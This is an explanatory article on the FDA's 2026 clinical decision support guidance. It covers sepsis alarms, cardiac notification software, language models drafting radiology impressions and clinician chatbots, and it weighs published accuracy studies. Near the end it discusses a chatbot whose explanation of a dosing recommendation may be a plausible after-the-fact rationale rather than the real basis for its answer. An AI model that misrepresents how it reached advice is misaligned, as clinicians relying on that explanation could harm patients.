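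The FDA regulates software that uses five heartbeat intervals, about four seconds of data at 75 beats a minute, to diagnose atrial fibrillation. It also regulates software that uses them only to report a possible irregularity and recommend more tests. This applies even when the intervals come from the patient's record, as they do in these examples. But if a doctor has annotated the ECG (the recording of the heart's electrical activity) with "the patient shows signs of Atrial Fibrillation", that sentence is medical information, and other software may use it without being regulated for that reason.

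Polsinelli noted in the National Law Review that the FDA had removed a statement calling sampling frequency an important consideration. The firm thought the agency might now be less likely to find a pattern in measurements that aren't truly continuous. That was a reasonable guess, but the FDA still gives "sampling frequency" as its reason in one of the heartbeat examples, and hourly readings are far from continuous, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the deletion.

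### How urgency moved from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4

In 2022 the FDA held that software for time-critical decisions failed Criterion 3. This was an odd reading, since software can advise a clinician even when the decision is urgent. The rule fits much better under Criterion 4, which requires that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, because that review takes time.

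On January 6, 2026, the FDA removed most of the references to urgency from its discussion of Criterion 3. Under Criterion 4, it wrote that it would consider how time-critical the decision is and how automated the software is. Two days later, Polsinelli pointed out that the FDA had left at least one statement in the new text that software for time-critical decisions did not meet Criterion 3, and suggested that this "may simply have been an oversight".

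The FDA reissued the guidance on January 29 and deleted the reference, which a table on the last page lists as a "minor correction" to pages 13 and 14. In March, Faruq and Deoras confirmed that urgency no longer counts under Criterion 3 but still counts under Criterion 4.

The move makes no difference for nearly every product, because an alarm that fails either Criterion 3 or Criterion 4 is a device. The FDA gives no example of an urgent program that is no longer a device because of the move.

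Moving urgency to Criterion 4 does protect the limits of the FDA's new policy on single answers. If urgency counted only under Criterion 3, a company with a 24-hour version of the heart calculator could argue that its product met every other criterion and so qualified for the policy. The company can't make that argument when urgency falls under Criterion 4.

Developers may also have gained a little room to argue. If the FDA's concern is a lack of time, a company could try to show in a usability test that clinicians have time to review the basis for its software's advice. However, the FDA also states flatly that software for a critical, time-sensitive task does not meet Criterion 4, which is hard to reconcile with treating urgency as one factor to "consider."

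### A sepsis model that missed two thirds of cases

The best-known evidence on sepsis alarms concerns a model from Epic, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model's first version on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert threshold they studied, it caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and correctly gave no alert in 83% of stays without sepsis (its specificity). It would have produced alerts in 18% of all stays, and about one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

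Other hospitals got very different results with the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in 2026, cites outside tests in which the area under the curve (AUC) ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The AUC, like the 74% figure for the ASCVD equation, measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Random ranking would score 0.5, so the lowest result was slightly worse than chance.

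Epic released a second version in November 2022. The first used one fixed formula everywhere, but each hospital trains the second on its own patients. This appears to have helped. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But performance varied a lot between institutions, and the model produced many alerts, few of them true. The researchers advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients and find ways to silence some alerts.

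A model can have an AUC near 0.9 and still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, but a nurse sees only the alerts. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, makes this point and adds that hospitals need to know the sensitivity and the share of true alerts at the threshold they will use.

### Working out how many alerts are true

The FDA has authorized two sepsis products. The first, in April 2024, was Prenosis' Sepsis ImmunoScore, which combines up to 22 measurements into a score and a risk category. It is only for patients whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reports an AUC of 0.81 for the product in a test on 746 patients. A doctor orders the product once, like a laboratory test, and its labelling rules out use as a continuous alarm.

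Bayesian Health's product, cleared on April 30, 2026, is an alarm. It uses 115 inputs from the record, covers every adult in the emergency department or hospital whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and recalculates within an hour of new data. When a patient's risk is high enough, a flag appears in the record. The FDA (2026) published a summary of the company's test on 7,732 hospital visits at four hospitals, with these results:

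| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 185 | 784 |
| Not flagged | 48 | 6,715 |

A sepsis case counts as flagged only if the alarm went off within 24 hours of onset. By that measure, the alarm flagged 185 of 233 sepsis cases (79.4%) and did not flag 89.5% of the other visits. Of the 969 visits counted as flagged, 185 (19%) involved sepsis.

The result for individual flags is worse, because the alarm can go off several times for one patient. Of its 1,895 flags, 221 (11.7%) were true. At a hospital with 100 such visits a day, staff would see about 25 flags, and about three would be true.

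The main reason is that sepsis is uncommon among people who come to a hospital. Only 3% of the visits in the test involved it, so a small error rate among the other 97% produced far more false flags than correct ones. If 20% of visits involved sepsis, the same alarm would flag about 159 visits with sepsis and 84 without it out of every 1,000, and 65% of the flagged visits would be real cases. A company can therefore make its alarm look much better by testing it on sicker patients.

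The alarm could be good enough even though only 11.7% of its flags are correct. Checking eight or nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis may be worthwhile if the check takes two minutes and the treatment saves a life. But staff who have dealt with seven false flags may not hurry to the eighth, and the 48 patients the alarm missed may get less attention if nurses come to rely on it.

In the test, a flag counted as true if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so an alarm that went off hours late could still count as a success. The 79.4% therefore doesn't measure how much warning a hospital will get.

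CIDRAP reports more encouraging evidence from a 2022 study of more than 764,000 patient visits at five hospitals. Sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the system's alerts. That is a large effect if the alerts caused it, but clinicians choose which alerts to act on, and wards that respond quickly to alerts may also be better staffed and faster at other care. A trial that randomly assigned wards to use the alerts would be much more convincing.

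The FDA cleared Bayesian's sepsis alarm, citing "the totality of device performance", even though the product missed the company's own target. Bayesian had planned to show that sensitivity was above 80% even at the bottom of the margin of error, but the bottom was 74.2%. The FDA also found the alarm, which monitors all patients, substantially equivalent to a test that doctors order for patients they already suspect of having sepsis. That stretches the idea of equivalence quite far. Still, the missed target is public, and the company has a plan to monitor the alarm's performance after sale and tell users the results. A company that skips review doesn't have to disclose missed targets or do such monitoring and reporting.

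### The alarms that skipped review

Only Bayesian and Prenosis had products in the FDA's sepsis category in May 2026, according to a third-party database page, *FDA Product Code SAK*. Epic did not, although hundreds of hospitals have installed its sepsis model. Hospitals have also built their own sepsis alarms. Health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without first testing them on their own patients, according to the multicentre study of Epic's second version.

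These alarms closely match the FDA's sepsis example. If the agency means what it wrote, hospitals across the country are relying on medical devices it has never reviewed.

The FDA has mostly responded by making a legal route available. When the FDA (2024) authorized ImmunoScore, it created a Class II category for software that helps predict or diagnose sepsis. The category allows alarms if clinicians don't rely on the software alone, and later products can use the 510(k) route. The agency kept its sepsis example in the 2026 guidance. It does not appear to have taken any public enforcement action against a hospital or a record vendor over an uncleared sepsis alarm.

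This is different from enforcement discretion, because the FDA has not promised to leave these products alone. But in practice the vendors have had much the same freedom as the maker of a heart-risk calculator, whose product the FDA considers less risky.

That is rather unfair to Bayesian. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record, the agency received the company's application on March 6, 2025, and took almost 14 months to review it. A hospital choosing between Bayesian's alarm and one that comes with its electronic health record system may not care which has been through FDA review.

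The FDA has some reason to be cautious. If it suddenly ordered hundreds of hospitals to switch off their alarms, some patients the alarms would have caught might die. Epic's second version would also be hard to review, since each hospital trains its own copy and a good result at one hospital is weak evidence that the alarm works at another. These are reasons to give vendors a deadline and ask for results from each hospital, but they don't explain why the FDA would keep calling the alarms devices for years without taking any visible action.

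### What the FDA asks of software that flags heart conditions

The FDA's rules for another kind of warning software show what a company has to do when the agency regulates its product. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists a Federal Register notice of September 10 that classifies "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software". The order put the software in Class II with special controls, which are requirements written for that type of device. *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that the order took effect on September 11, but the classification had applied since August 3, 2023, so the order did not impose new rules on the industry.

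The category began with Viz HCM, a program that checks ordinary ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), a disease that thickens the heart muscle. It suggests further tests but doesn't diagnose the disease. Its task isn't very urgent, but it analyses an ECG waveform, which the FDA treats as a pattern. Apple's hypertension notification falls under the same regulation, according to RegDataLab's *SFR — Hypertension Machine Learning-Based Notification Software Class II*.

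FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* sets out the special controls. Among other things, a company must:

- test the software on real-world data from at least three geographically diverse sites that played no part in training it
- report the results for each site and for relevant demographic groups
- study whether users misunderstand the output
- state the software's expected performance and limits on the label, and warn users not to treat the absence of a flag as proof that the patient is healthy

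A company whose heart-risk calculator falls under the FDA's policy on single answers doesn't have to do any of this.

The results for Viz HCM show why such details matter. The software was tested on ECGs from 291 patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM) and 2,905 without it. It flagged 199 of the patients with HCM and 25 of those without, so 89% of its flags were right. But 9% of the patients in the test had HCM, and the FDA's calculation for actual use assumes that only 0.2% do. At that rate, 13.7% of the flags would be right. An unregulated company would probably advertise the 89% figure.

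The breakdown by group is also useful to doctors. The software caught 75% of the men with HCM but only 61% of the women, so a woman it doesn't flag has less reason than a man to feel reassured. The FDA's requirement for diverse sites is less impressive, because the agency set it in the same decision in which it accepted a test from two hospitals in the Boston area and one in nearby Salem.

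## Software that drafts a radiology report

The FDA regulates stroke programs that work from a radiologist's findings because doctors have to act on their output within minutes. It is much more lenient toward a program that uses the same kind of findings to help the radiologist finish a report.

A radiology report has two main parts. In the findings, the radiologist describes what she sees in the image. In the impression, usually a few lines at the end, she says what it means and often what to do next. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (2026), Phadke, Suresh and colleagues call the impression the most critical part because it is the main way radiologists communicate with patients and the doctors who order scans.

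The program in the FDA's example analyses the radiologist's findings and drafts a summary, much like an impression, for a radiology or pathology report. The summary includes "a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines". A clinician should then review, revise and finalize the draft.

The FDA doesn't say what kind of software this is, but outside readers quickly took it to be generative AI, including STAT News in *FDA Announces Sweeping Changes to Oversight of Wearables, AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who thinks the example "opens the door for many LLM [large language model] use cases". Lotter says the FDA would have regulated the program under the 2022 text because it gives a specific diagnostic recommendation, even though it doesn't analyze images.

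### Why the FDA leaves it alone

Suppose a radiologist dictates that a chest scan shows a solid 7 mm nodule in the right lung. The program drafts a two-line impression that mentions the nodule, recommends another scan in six to twelve months and names the guideline behind that advice. The program processes only text, the guideline is a respectable source, and the radiologist has time to look it up. The program fails only Criterion 3, because it gives a single recommendation, and the FDA's policy on single recommendations covers that failure.

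The guidance describes several other programs that work from a radiologist's report, and small differences in design change the result.

| What the program does | FDA's position | Criterion it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a summary with one recommendation from the radiologist's findings | Leaves it alone | 3 |
| Does the same, but also analyses the image | Regulates it | 1 |
| Does the same, but bases its recommendation on sources nobody can verify | Regulates it | 2 |
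| Lists follow-up options when a report mentions low bone density | Not a device, if it meets Criterion 4 | None |
| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without explaining how it chose them | Regulates it | 4 |

The mammogram program is the most worrying example for developers of language models. It works from text, offers a list and isn't used for urgent decisions, but the FDA still regulates it because the clinician can't tell which parts of the record it considered, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables influenced the advice. A language model that writes a fluent impression without giving reasons would have much the same problem.

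Asked about language models at the FDA's town hall in March, Deoras said that software that uses them may meet Criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables a clinician to review the basis for its recommendations. This mostly repeats the criterion, so it won't help developers much, but it confirms that the FDA hasn't ruled out language models.

A developer could strengthen its legal position by removing the recommendation. The guidance lists patient summaries among the functions that meet Criterion 3. Covington adds that the FDA has previously treated some clinical documentation software as administrative support, which doesn't have to meet the four criteria at all. A program that only summarizes the findings may therefore not be a device. Adding one line of advice would make it a device, though one the FDA has chosen not to regulate. Covington says the agency's view of the many documentation tools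 in between remains unclear.

### When the program reads the image

Criterion 1 rules out software that acquires, processes or analyses a medical image. The FDA reads "medical image" broadly, to include X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI scans, pathology slides and photographs of skin taken for a medical purpose. An ordinary photo also counts if someone runs software on it to check a mole.

The FDA interprets "analyse" just as broadly. Software counts as analysing an image if it sharpens the image, measures something in it or marks an abnormal structure. Offering several possible diagnoses doesn't exempt a program either, because the agency regulates software that ranks them based on the appearance of an abnormality. The American College of Radiology (ACR) told its members that the 2026 update did not change this part of the policy.

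If the program in the nodule example took the measurement itself, it would therefore be a regulated device, even if its draft were the same word for word. The distinction makes sense. A radiologist who has just written "right lung" will probably notice a draft that says "left". But if the software supplies the 7 mm, she has to measure the nodule herself to catch an error, which is presumably the work she wanted the software to do.

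The bigger market is on the regulated side of that line. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts reports from the images, earlier scans and the patient's history. It gives the shortage of radiologists as the reason for the project, citing a 32% shortfall of consultants in the United Kingdom. A program that drafts only the impression can't do much about that shortage, because a radiologist still has to read the whole scan.

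The FDA may also have left a way around the rule. It says other software may use, as medical information, a summary of what a legally marketed computer-aided detection (CAD) program found, such as "twelve CAD annotations are present." A hospital could connect a cleared detection program to an unreviewed drafting program, and together they would produce the report's impression from the image. The FDA could object that its example refers to a radiologist's findings, but Criterion 2 seems to allow the arrangement. The radiologist would then be checking a summary of findings she hadn't made.

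### What counts as medical information

Criterion 2 requires software to work with medical information. In 2022 the FDA limited medical information about a patient to the type that "normally is, and generally can be" communicated in a clinical conversation. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a transcript of the 2022 version, also includes the FDA's explanation that the information's relevance to the decision must be well understood and accepted.

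The 2026 definition is looser, covering information "used in, or that relates to" a patient's care. Information that clinicians don't commonly discuss can now qualify if "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance and a clinician can understand it in context.

Suppose several good studies show that a new blood marker predicts which lung nodules are cancerous, but most doctors have never mentioned it to a colleague. Software that used the marker would probably have failed the 2022 test because doctors didn't normally discuss it. Under the 2026 test, the studies could be enough. This is an improvement, since doctors' habits often lag behind the evidence.

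In a footnote, the FDA says acceptable sources should reflect knowledge that is widely recognized in the medical or scientific community and supported by scientific evidence. Its examples are peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines, consensus documents, textbooks, and reference material from accredited medical institutions, government agencies and professional organizations.

That list is broad, and even within the peer-reviewed literature many papers contradict each other, so a developer with one favourable paper can't be sure that it counts as "widely recognized". Covington also points out that the FDA doesn't address tools that rely on proprietary algorithms, new kinds of data or emerging evidence.

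### Can a language model meet that test?

Companies usually train large language models on a mixture of textbooks, journal articles, web pages and forum posts. The FDA regulates the radiology program if the program "utilizes information that cannot be verified and validated" as coming from accepted sources to generate its recommendation. The FDA doesn't say whether a model "utilizes" its training data in this sense.

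On one reading, Criterion 2 covers only the information that software displays or analyses, here the radiologist's findings and a guideline, and not the text used to train the model. If the program names the guideline, gives its version and shows the relevant passage, the radiologist can verify the recommendation without knowing how the model was trained. Doctors have also picked up ideas from unreliable sources, and their colleagues judge their advice by whether the evidence supports it. Hardian Health notes that the guidance assesses tools by what they are used for, not how they work, which supports this reading.

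The other answer is that a model uses everything it learned whenever it writes a sentence. Nobody can show that a particular recommendation came from a textbook rather than a forum. Citing a guideline doesn't prove much, because the model may have reached its conclusion some other way and added the citation afterwards. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) says that certain generative features can qualify if clinicians can verify the logic and the inputs, but warns that makers of "black-box large language models" should still expect device oversight.

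The FDA probably did not intend the stricter reading. It would exclude nearly every language model, which would mean the agency wrote its example mainly for older, rule-based software when most of the industry was building something else. But the wording supports that reading, and a later commissioner could adopt it without changing the guidance.

A cautious developer can avoid most of the problem by having the language model write the summary and ordinary code look up the recommendation in a table taken from the guideline. The model might still misread the size of the nodule, but the source of the advice would be clear.

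### How good the drafts are

Phadke and colleagues tested the kind of software in the FDA's example. For each of 200 CT reports from a cancer centre in Florida, they compared three impressions: the radiologist's own, one from a general-purpose language model, and one from a commercial model trained further on the centre's reports. Ten clinicians rated the impressions without knowing who or what had written them.

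Independent radiologists had no real preference between the human-written impressions and the commercial model's. They disliked the general-purpose model's impressions, which averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the human-written ones. The oncologists who rated them didn't seem to dislike them. Ratings of possible harm were low for all three sets of impressions.

These results are encouraging but not very strong. Seven of the fourteen authors list an affiliation with Rad AI, a company in this business. The raters agreed about correctness roughly as often as they would have by chance. That can happen when nearly every rating is high, but it weakens the finding of no difference. The researchers also didn't measure time saved or how radiologists edited the drafts.

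Radiologists preferred the commercial model partly because it had learned from their old reports, but one hospital's old reports are not on the FDA's list of accepted sources. On the strict reading of Criterion 2, that model could be harder to defend legally than one trained only on textbooks.

Other tests of text-only software had sharply different results. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* covers summaries of reports on thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from a brain artery. Four models hallucinated (stated things the report didn't support) in 23–25% of cases. About 45% of the hallucinations concerned which side the vessel was on. The models were small, and newer ones probably do better, but naming the wrong side is a serious error in a stroke patient.

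In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), language models did better at a simpler task, rearranging dictated reports into a standard structure. Radiologists checked 45 of the results and found no clinically important omissions, but with so small a sample, the true rate of such omissions could still be about 6%.

The FDA still regulates software that reads the image, and researchers have studied this kind much more. Its error rates can be close to radiologists'. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found sentence errors in 12.3% of AI reports and 11.0% of human ones, counting both trivial and critical errors. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a larger chest X-ray study in which raters accepted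 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They judged that 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the human ones had missed something.

The fair comparison is with a radiologist who also makes mistakes, but the results depend heavily on the product. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested five image-reading models in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* and found hallucination rates from 0.3% to 17.4%. At the highest rate, a hospital would get a hallucination in about one report in six.

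### How much time they save

The largest study of documentation time, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), covered 11,980 X-ray readings that radiologists at Northwestern Medicine did with an AI draft during live care. Documentation was 15.5% more efficient, and reviewers found no change in accuracy. According to AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*, the researchers compared these readings with readings of the same types of X-ray done without the model. The study was not randomized, so other differences between the two groups could account for some of the gain.

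Smaller studies report bigger time savings. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), the average time radiologists reported for reading a CT scan and writing the report fell from 26.25 minutes to 13.13 when they could edit an AI draft. But the researchers present this result as preliminary and did not test whether the finished reports were accurate.

All of these savings come from software that drafts from the image. A 40-word impression is quick to dictate, so the software the FDA leaves alone probably saves less time per report, though it may still spare a tired radiologist some effort.

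### Whether radiologists catch the mistakes

Gary Weissman, who studies the regulation of clinical AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told STAT News that it is "unclear how generative AI systems fit into this framework". One reply is that they don't have to fit perfectly in the FDA's example, because a clinician reviews and finalizes every report and corrects any errors in the draft, as she would in a trainee's.

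The reply is stronger here than for most medical software, because the radiologist wrote the findings herself and knows what the summary should contain. But it depends on her reading the draft carefully. One risk Lotter lists is that the clinician doesn't catch a wrong recommendation.

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), an early pilot, supports the reply. Researchers planted one to three errors in half of the simulated AI drafts. Average reporting time fell 24%, from 573 seconds to 435, and the finished reports did not have significantly more clinically significant errors than reports written from a standard template. With only three readers, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase.

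More recent tests suggest that reviewers miss quite a few errors. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) had one radiologist check 100 AI-drafted reports against the X-rays. The radiologist found clinically significant errors in eight. Two weeks later, with the model's step-by-step reasoning also available, the same radiologist found errors in those eight reports and in three more. If all eleven judgments were right, the first check missed 27% of the faulty reports.

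In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists looked for errors that researchers had planted in reports. When a report contained five to seven planted errors, they logged 4.2 on average, so they must have missed some even though their only task was to find errors. But they judged 71% of the planted hallucinations clinically insignificant, although the researchers had intended every one to be significant. Many of the errors that radiologists miss would presumably do little harm.

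Wrong AI advice can also lead radiologists to make mistakes. In a mammography experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, they followed deliberately wrong advice about a third of the time. Experience may offer some protection, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, which reports a chest-imaging study of persuasive but incorrect explanations from language models.

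In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts wrote somewhat better reports than those who started from scratch, with average quality scores of 4.36 versus 4.12. A senior radiologist then revised and finalized every report. This second review helps, but the FDA asks for only one clinician and doesn't say what a proper review involves. A program that lets her sign the draft with one click, without opening the guideline, seems to fit the FDA's example as well as one that makes her confirm each line.

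Careful review also uses up some of the time the software saves. In the 100-report test, the median check took 24.5 seconds without the model's reasoning and 42.5 seconds with it. A department that bought the software to read more scans would have a reason to prefer the quicker check, even though it found errors in fewer reports.

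## Chatbots that answer doctors' questions

A doctor who asks a chatbot a question usually doesn't know the answer, so a mistake is much harder to spot than it is for a radiologist checking a summary of her own findings. Whether these chatbots are medical devices depends mostly on Criterion 4, which requires that clinicians be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation.

### The products doctors use

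OpenEvidence is the most popular of these chatbots. It searches a curated collection of medical sources, and a language model writes an answer from the results, with citations. To sign up, users need the identification number that the federal government issues to licensed providers. The core product is free because drug and device companies pay to advertise on it, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). The company says that clinicians used it in nearly 27 million patient encounters in April 2026.

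Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study in *JAMA* that covered 950,000 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The number who used OpenEvidence each month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. They submitted 270 million queries, 51.9% of them about clinical decisions.

A French-language article on the same study, *OpenEvidence* (2026), reports that 33.1% of the questions were about treatment and 13.9% about diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, so their interpretation of the data calls for more caution than their count of users.

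OpenAI launched a rival, ChatGPT for Clinicians, in spring 2026. It is free for verified American doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians*. The chatbot answers questions with citations, drafts notes and referral letters, and helps users reason through possible diagnoses. OpenAI also sells a version to hospitals and says that millions of clinicians worldwide use ChatGPT every week, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI gives U.S. clinicians free access to a dedicated ChatGPT for healthcare*.

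OpenAI says on its help page that the product should "support, not replace, professional judgment" and that clinicians should independently verify information as appropriate. The page doesn't mention the FDA, but this wording is very close to the FDA's own for Criteria 3 and 4. In its App Store listing, OpenEvidence calls its product "Clinical Decision Support for Healthcare Professionals" and says that every answer has sources. Neither company claims in these passages to meet the four criteria, but the wording would help either one argue that it does. A company doesn't need the FDA's permission to decide that its software is non-device CDS.

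### The first three criteria

A chatbot can often meet the first three criteria. It can meet Criterion 1 if doctors type their questions, because it then analyses text rather than an image or a signal. A chatbot that interprets a photograph of a rash would fail. The FDA accepts sources such as journals and guidelines under Criterion 2. Checking that every user is a clinician helps meet Criterion 3, because software that gives recommendations to patients is a device.

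The FDA's examples of software that meets these three criteria include a program that matches a patient's information to "peer-reviewed literature publications on related topics". The OpenEvidence chatbot does roughly this, then writes an answer that may tell the doctor what to prescribe.

A chatbot fits the rules badly because the FDA judges software one function at a time, but a chatbot has a single text box, and the kind of output it gives depends largely on the user's question, which the company can't know in advance. If a doctor asks which drugs treat gout, she gets a list, which meets Criterion 3. If she asks which one to give a particular patient, she may get a single drug. The FDA's policy on single recommendations covers that answer only if no other option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

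### What Criterion 4 asks for

To meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends four disclosures:

1. The purpose of the software, including its intended users and patients.
2. The medical information it needs as input, with plain instructions on how to obtain that information, why it is relevant and how good it has to be.
3. A plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm. This includes the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that a clinician can judge whether it suits her patients.
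4. Relevant facts about the individual patient, along with anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted data.

The first three can go in a manual, but the fourth has to come with each output.

The FDA relaxed the third item in 2026. In 2022 it had asked for a summary of the logic or methods behind the recommendations. It now asks for a summary of the "general approach", at a level of detail that suits the user, and says only that this could include the logic or methods. It also wants companies to avoid "information overload" by putting the information most relevant to the decision first and providing further detail as appropriate. This is sensible, since a busy doctor won't read a long description of an algorithm, but it also makes it somewhat easier for a company to justify putting an awkward result, such as poor accuracy in older patients, where few doctors will look.

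Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), an industry commentary, interprets Criterion 4 as not requiring access to source code, training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). That seems right, but the FDA does recommend describing the training data well enough for a clinician to assess whether it represents their patients. It is hard to see how a developer could usefully describe the data behind a language model trained on a large part of the internet. The developer would probably do better to describe the collection the chatbot searches and publish test results for different kinds of question.

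The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to find out whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. At the agency's town hall in March, someone asked what evidence would be suitable. Deoras replied that the agency had no specific recommendations but might ask for such evidence if it had doubts about a product, according to the FDA's transcript. Developers therefore have to design their own tests without knowing whether the agency would accept them.

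### The FDA's account of automation bias

The FDA cares about independent review mainly because of automation bias, which can lead to errors of commission and omission. A doctor makes an error of commission if she prescribes the wrong dose because a chatbot suggested it, and an error of omission if she overlooks a dangerous drug interaction because the chatbot didn't mention it. Citations do little to prevent errors of omission because the answer contains no statement about the interaction for her to check.

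The FDA argues that automation bias gets worse in urgent situations because the clinician has less time to consider other information. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the agency supports this concern with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute, written before smartphones were widespread, and that doctors routinely make urgent decisions.

The FDA should be able to find a better citation, but the paper's age doesn't make the concern wrong, as the mammography experiment with deliberately wrong AI advice suggests. A more serious problem is that the FDA's explanation is mostly about urgency, while a doctor who has plenty of time may still accept a wrong answer because the earlier answers were right.

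### Two tools that pass and two that fail

The FDA illustrates Criterion 4 with several programs, none of them for urgent use. One lists treatments for patients with end-stage kidney disease.

| Tool | Where its advice comes from | What the clinician can see | Meets Criterion 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease treatments | Practice guidelines | The guidelines, the inputs, how the patient matches each treatment's criteria, and any missing data | Yes |
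| Ranked chemotherapy drugs | A database of clinical studies | Full study reports, how the developer chose them, which ones best match the patient, and drug warnings | Yes |
| Ranked depression treatments | A database of clinical studies | The inputs, but not the full reports, the best-matching studies or the drug warnings | No |
| Follow-up after a mammogram | An algorithm trained on 100,000 cases | The purpose and a summary of performance, but not the exact inputs, details of the test data or the key variables | No |

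The chemotherapy and depression tools are nearly the same program. Both search a database of studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics, then rank the treatments. The developer of the depression tool could probably fix its problem without changing the ranking, by linking to the full studies, marking those that best match the patient and adding the warnings from the drug labels.

Criterion 4 doesn't test whether the advice is good. The depression tool would still be a device even if its treatment ranking were excellent, while a chemotherapy tool with a mediocre ranking could avoid regulation by linking to the studies behind it. This makes sense if doctors read the studies and notice when the ranking is poor. Otherwise, the links change the product's legal status without making patients safer.

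Links wouldn't let a doctor check the mammography tool's advice, because it comes from patterns in past cases and not from papers the doctor could read. A chatbot with citations looks like the chemotherapy tool on the screen, but the language model that writes its answers is more like the mammography tool. The chatbot can also have the depression tool's problem if the doctor has no subscription to the articles it cites.

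### Checking one answer

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot what dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, to prescribe for an 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation. The doctor types in the patient's age and her creatinine level (1.3 mg/dL), a measure of kidney function. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. The US label halves it for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: they are 80 or older, they weigh 60 kg or less, or their creatinine is 1.5 mg/dL or more.

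The chatbot recommends 5 mg twice a day and cites the label and a large trial. The patient's age meets one condition for a lower dose, but the doctor didn't mention her weight. If she weighs 55 kg, the recommended dose is twice what it should be, even though both citations are real and relevant. According to *OpenEvidence*, an editorial published with the *JAMA* study similarly says that a citation doesn't guarantee that the chatbot has interpreted the source properly or applied it correctly to the patient.

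The doctor can catch this mistake in about a minute by opening the label, reading the three conditions and remembering that her patient is small. A chatbot that followed the FDA's fourth recommendation would have made this easier by pointing out that the patient's weight was missing.

The doctor can read the two sources that the chatbot cited, but she doesn't know which others it left out or never found. For this reason, Mount Sinai's library guide, *OpenEvidence as Learning Tool*, advises users to keep comparing answers with trusted sources. OpenEvidence has since added a feature that grades the quality of the literature using GRADE, a standard framework for rating medical evidence (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). The grades should help a doctor who is about to rely on a weak study, but they don't show whether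 a strong one is missing.

The doctor may not know all the inputs either. With a simple search tool, the input is the question she types. ChatGPT for Clinicians also has a memory and can connect to other apps, so its answer might depend on an earlier conversation or a document she has forgotten. Undisclosed inputs are the first fault the FDA finds with the mammography tool.

Finally, she can't easily find out how often the chatbot answers dosing questions correctly. Most published evaluations use exam questions or test diagnosis, according to the French article, although doctors ask about treatment more than twice as often as about diagnosis.

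### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Suppose the doctor asks the chatbot to explain its recommendation, and it replies that the patient meets only one of the three conditions for a lower dose. This explanation is more text from the same model, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer. The model may have suggested 5 mg because that was the most common dose in its training data, and then produced a plausible argument for it.

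The kidney tool doesn't have this problem if it works as the FDA describes. It compares the patient's data with a guideline's criteria and shows which ones match, so its explanation is a record of what it did.

The doctor could test the chatbot's explanation by asking again and adding that the patient weighs 55 kg. If the answer is still 5 mg, the model was not applying the three conditions. If it changes to 2.5 mg, its explanation is more believable, at least for this question. Few doctors will have time to ask every question twice, but developers could easily run thousands of such tests and publish the results.

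How much this matters legally depends on what the "basis" for a recommendation means. If it means the evidence supporting the advice, a chatbot can meet Criterion 4 by showing good sources and explaining how they apply to the patient. But probably no language model can meet it yet if the basis is the process that produced the advice.

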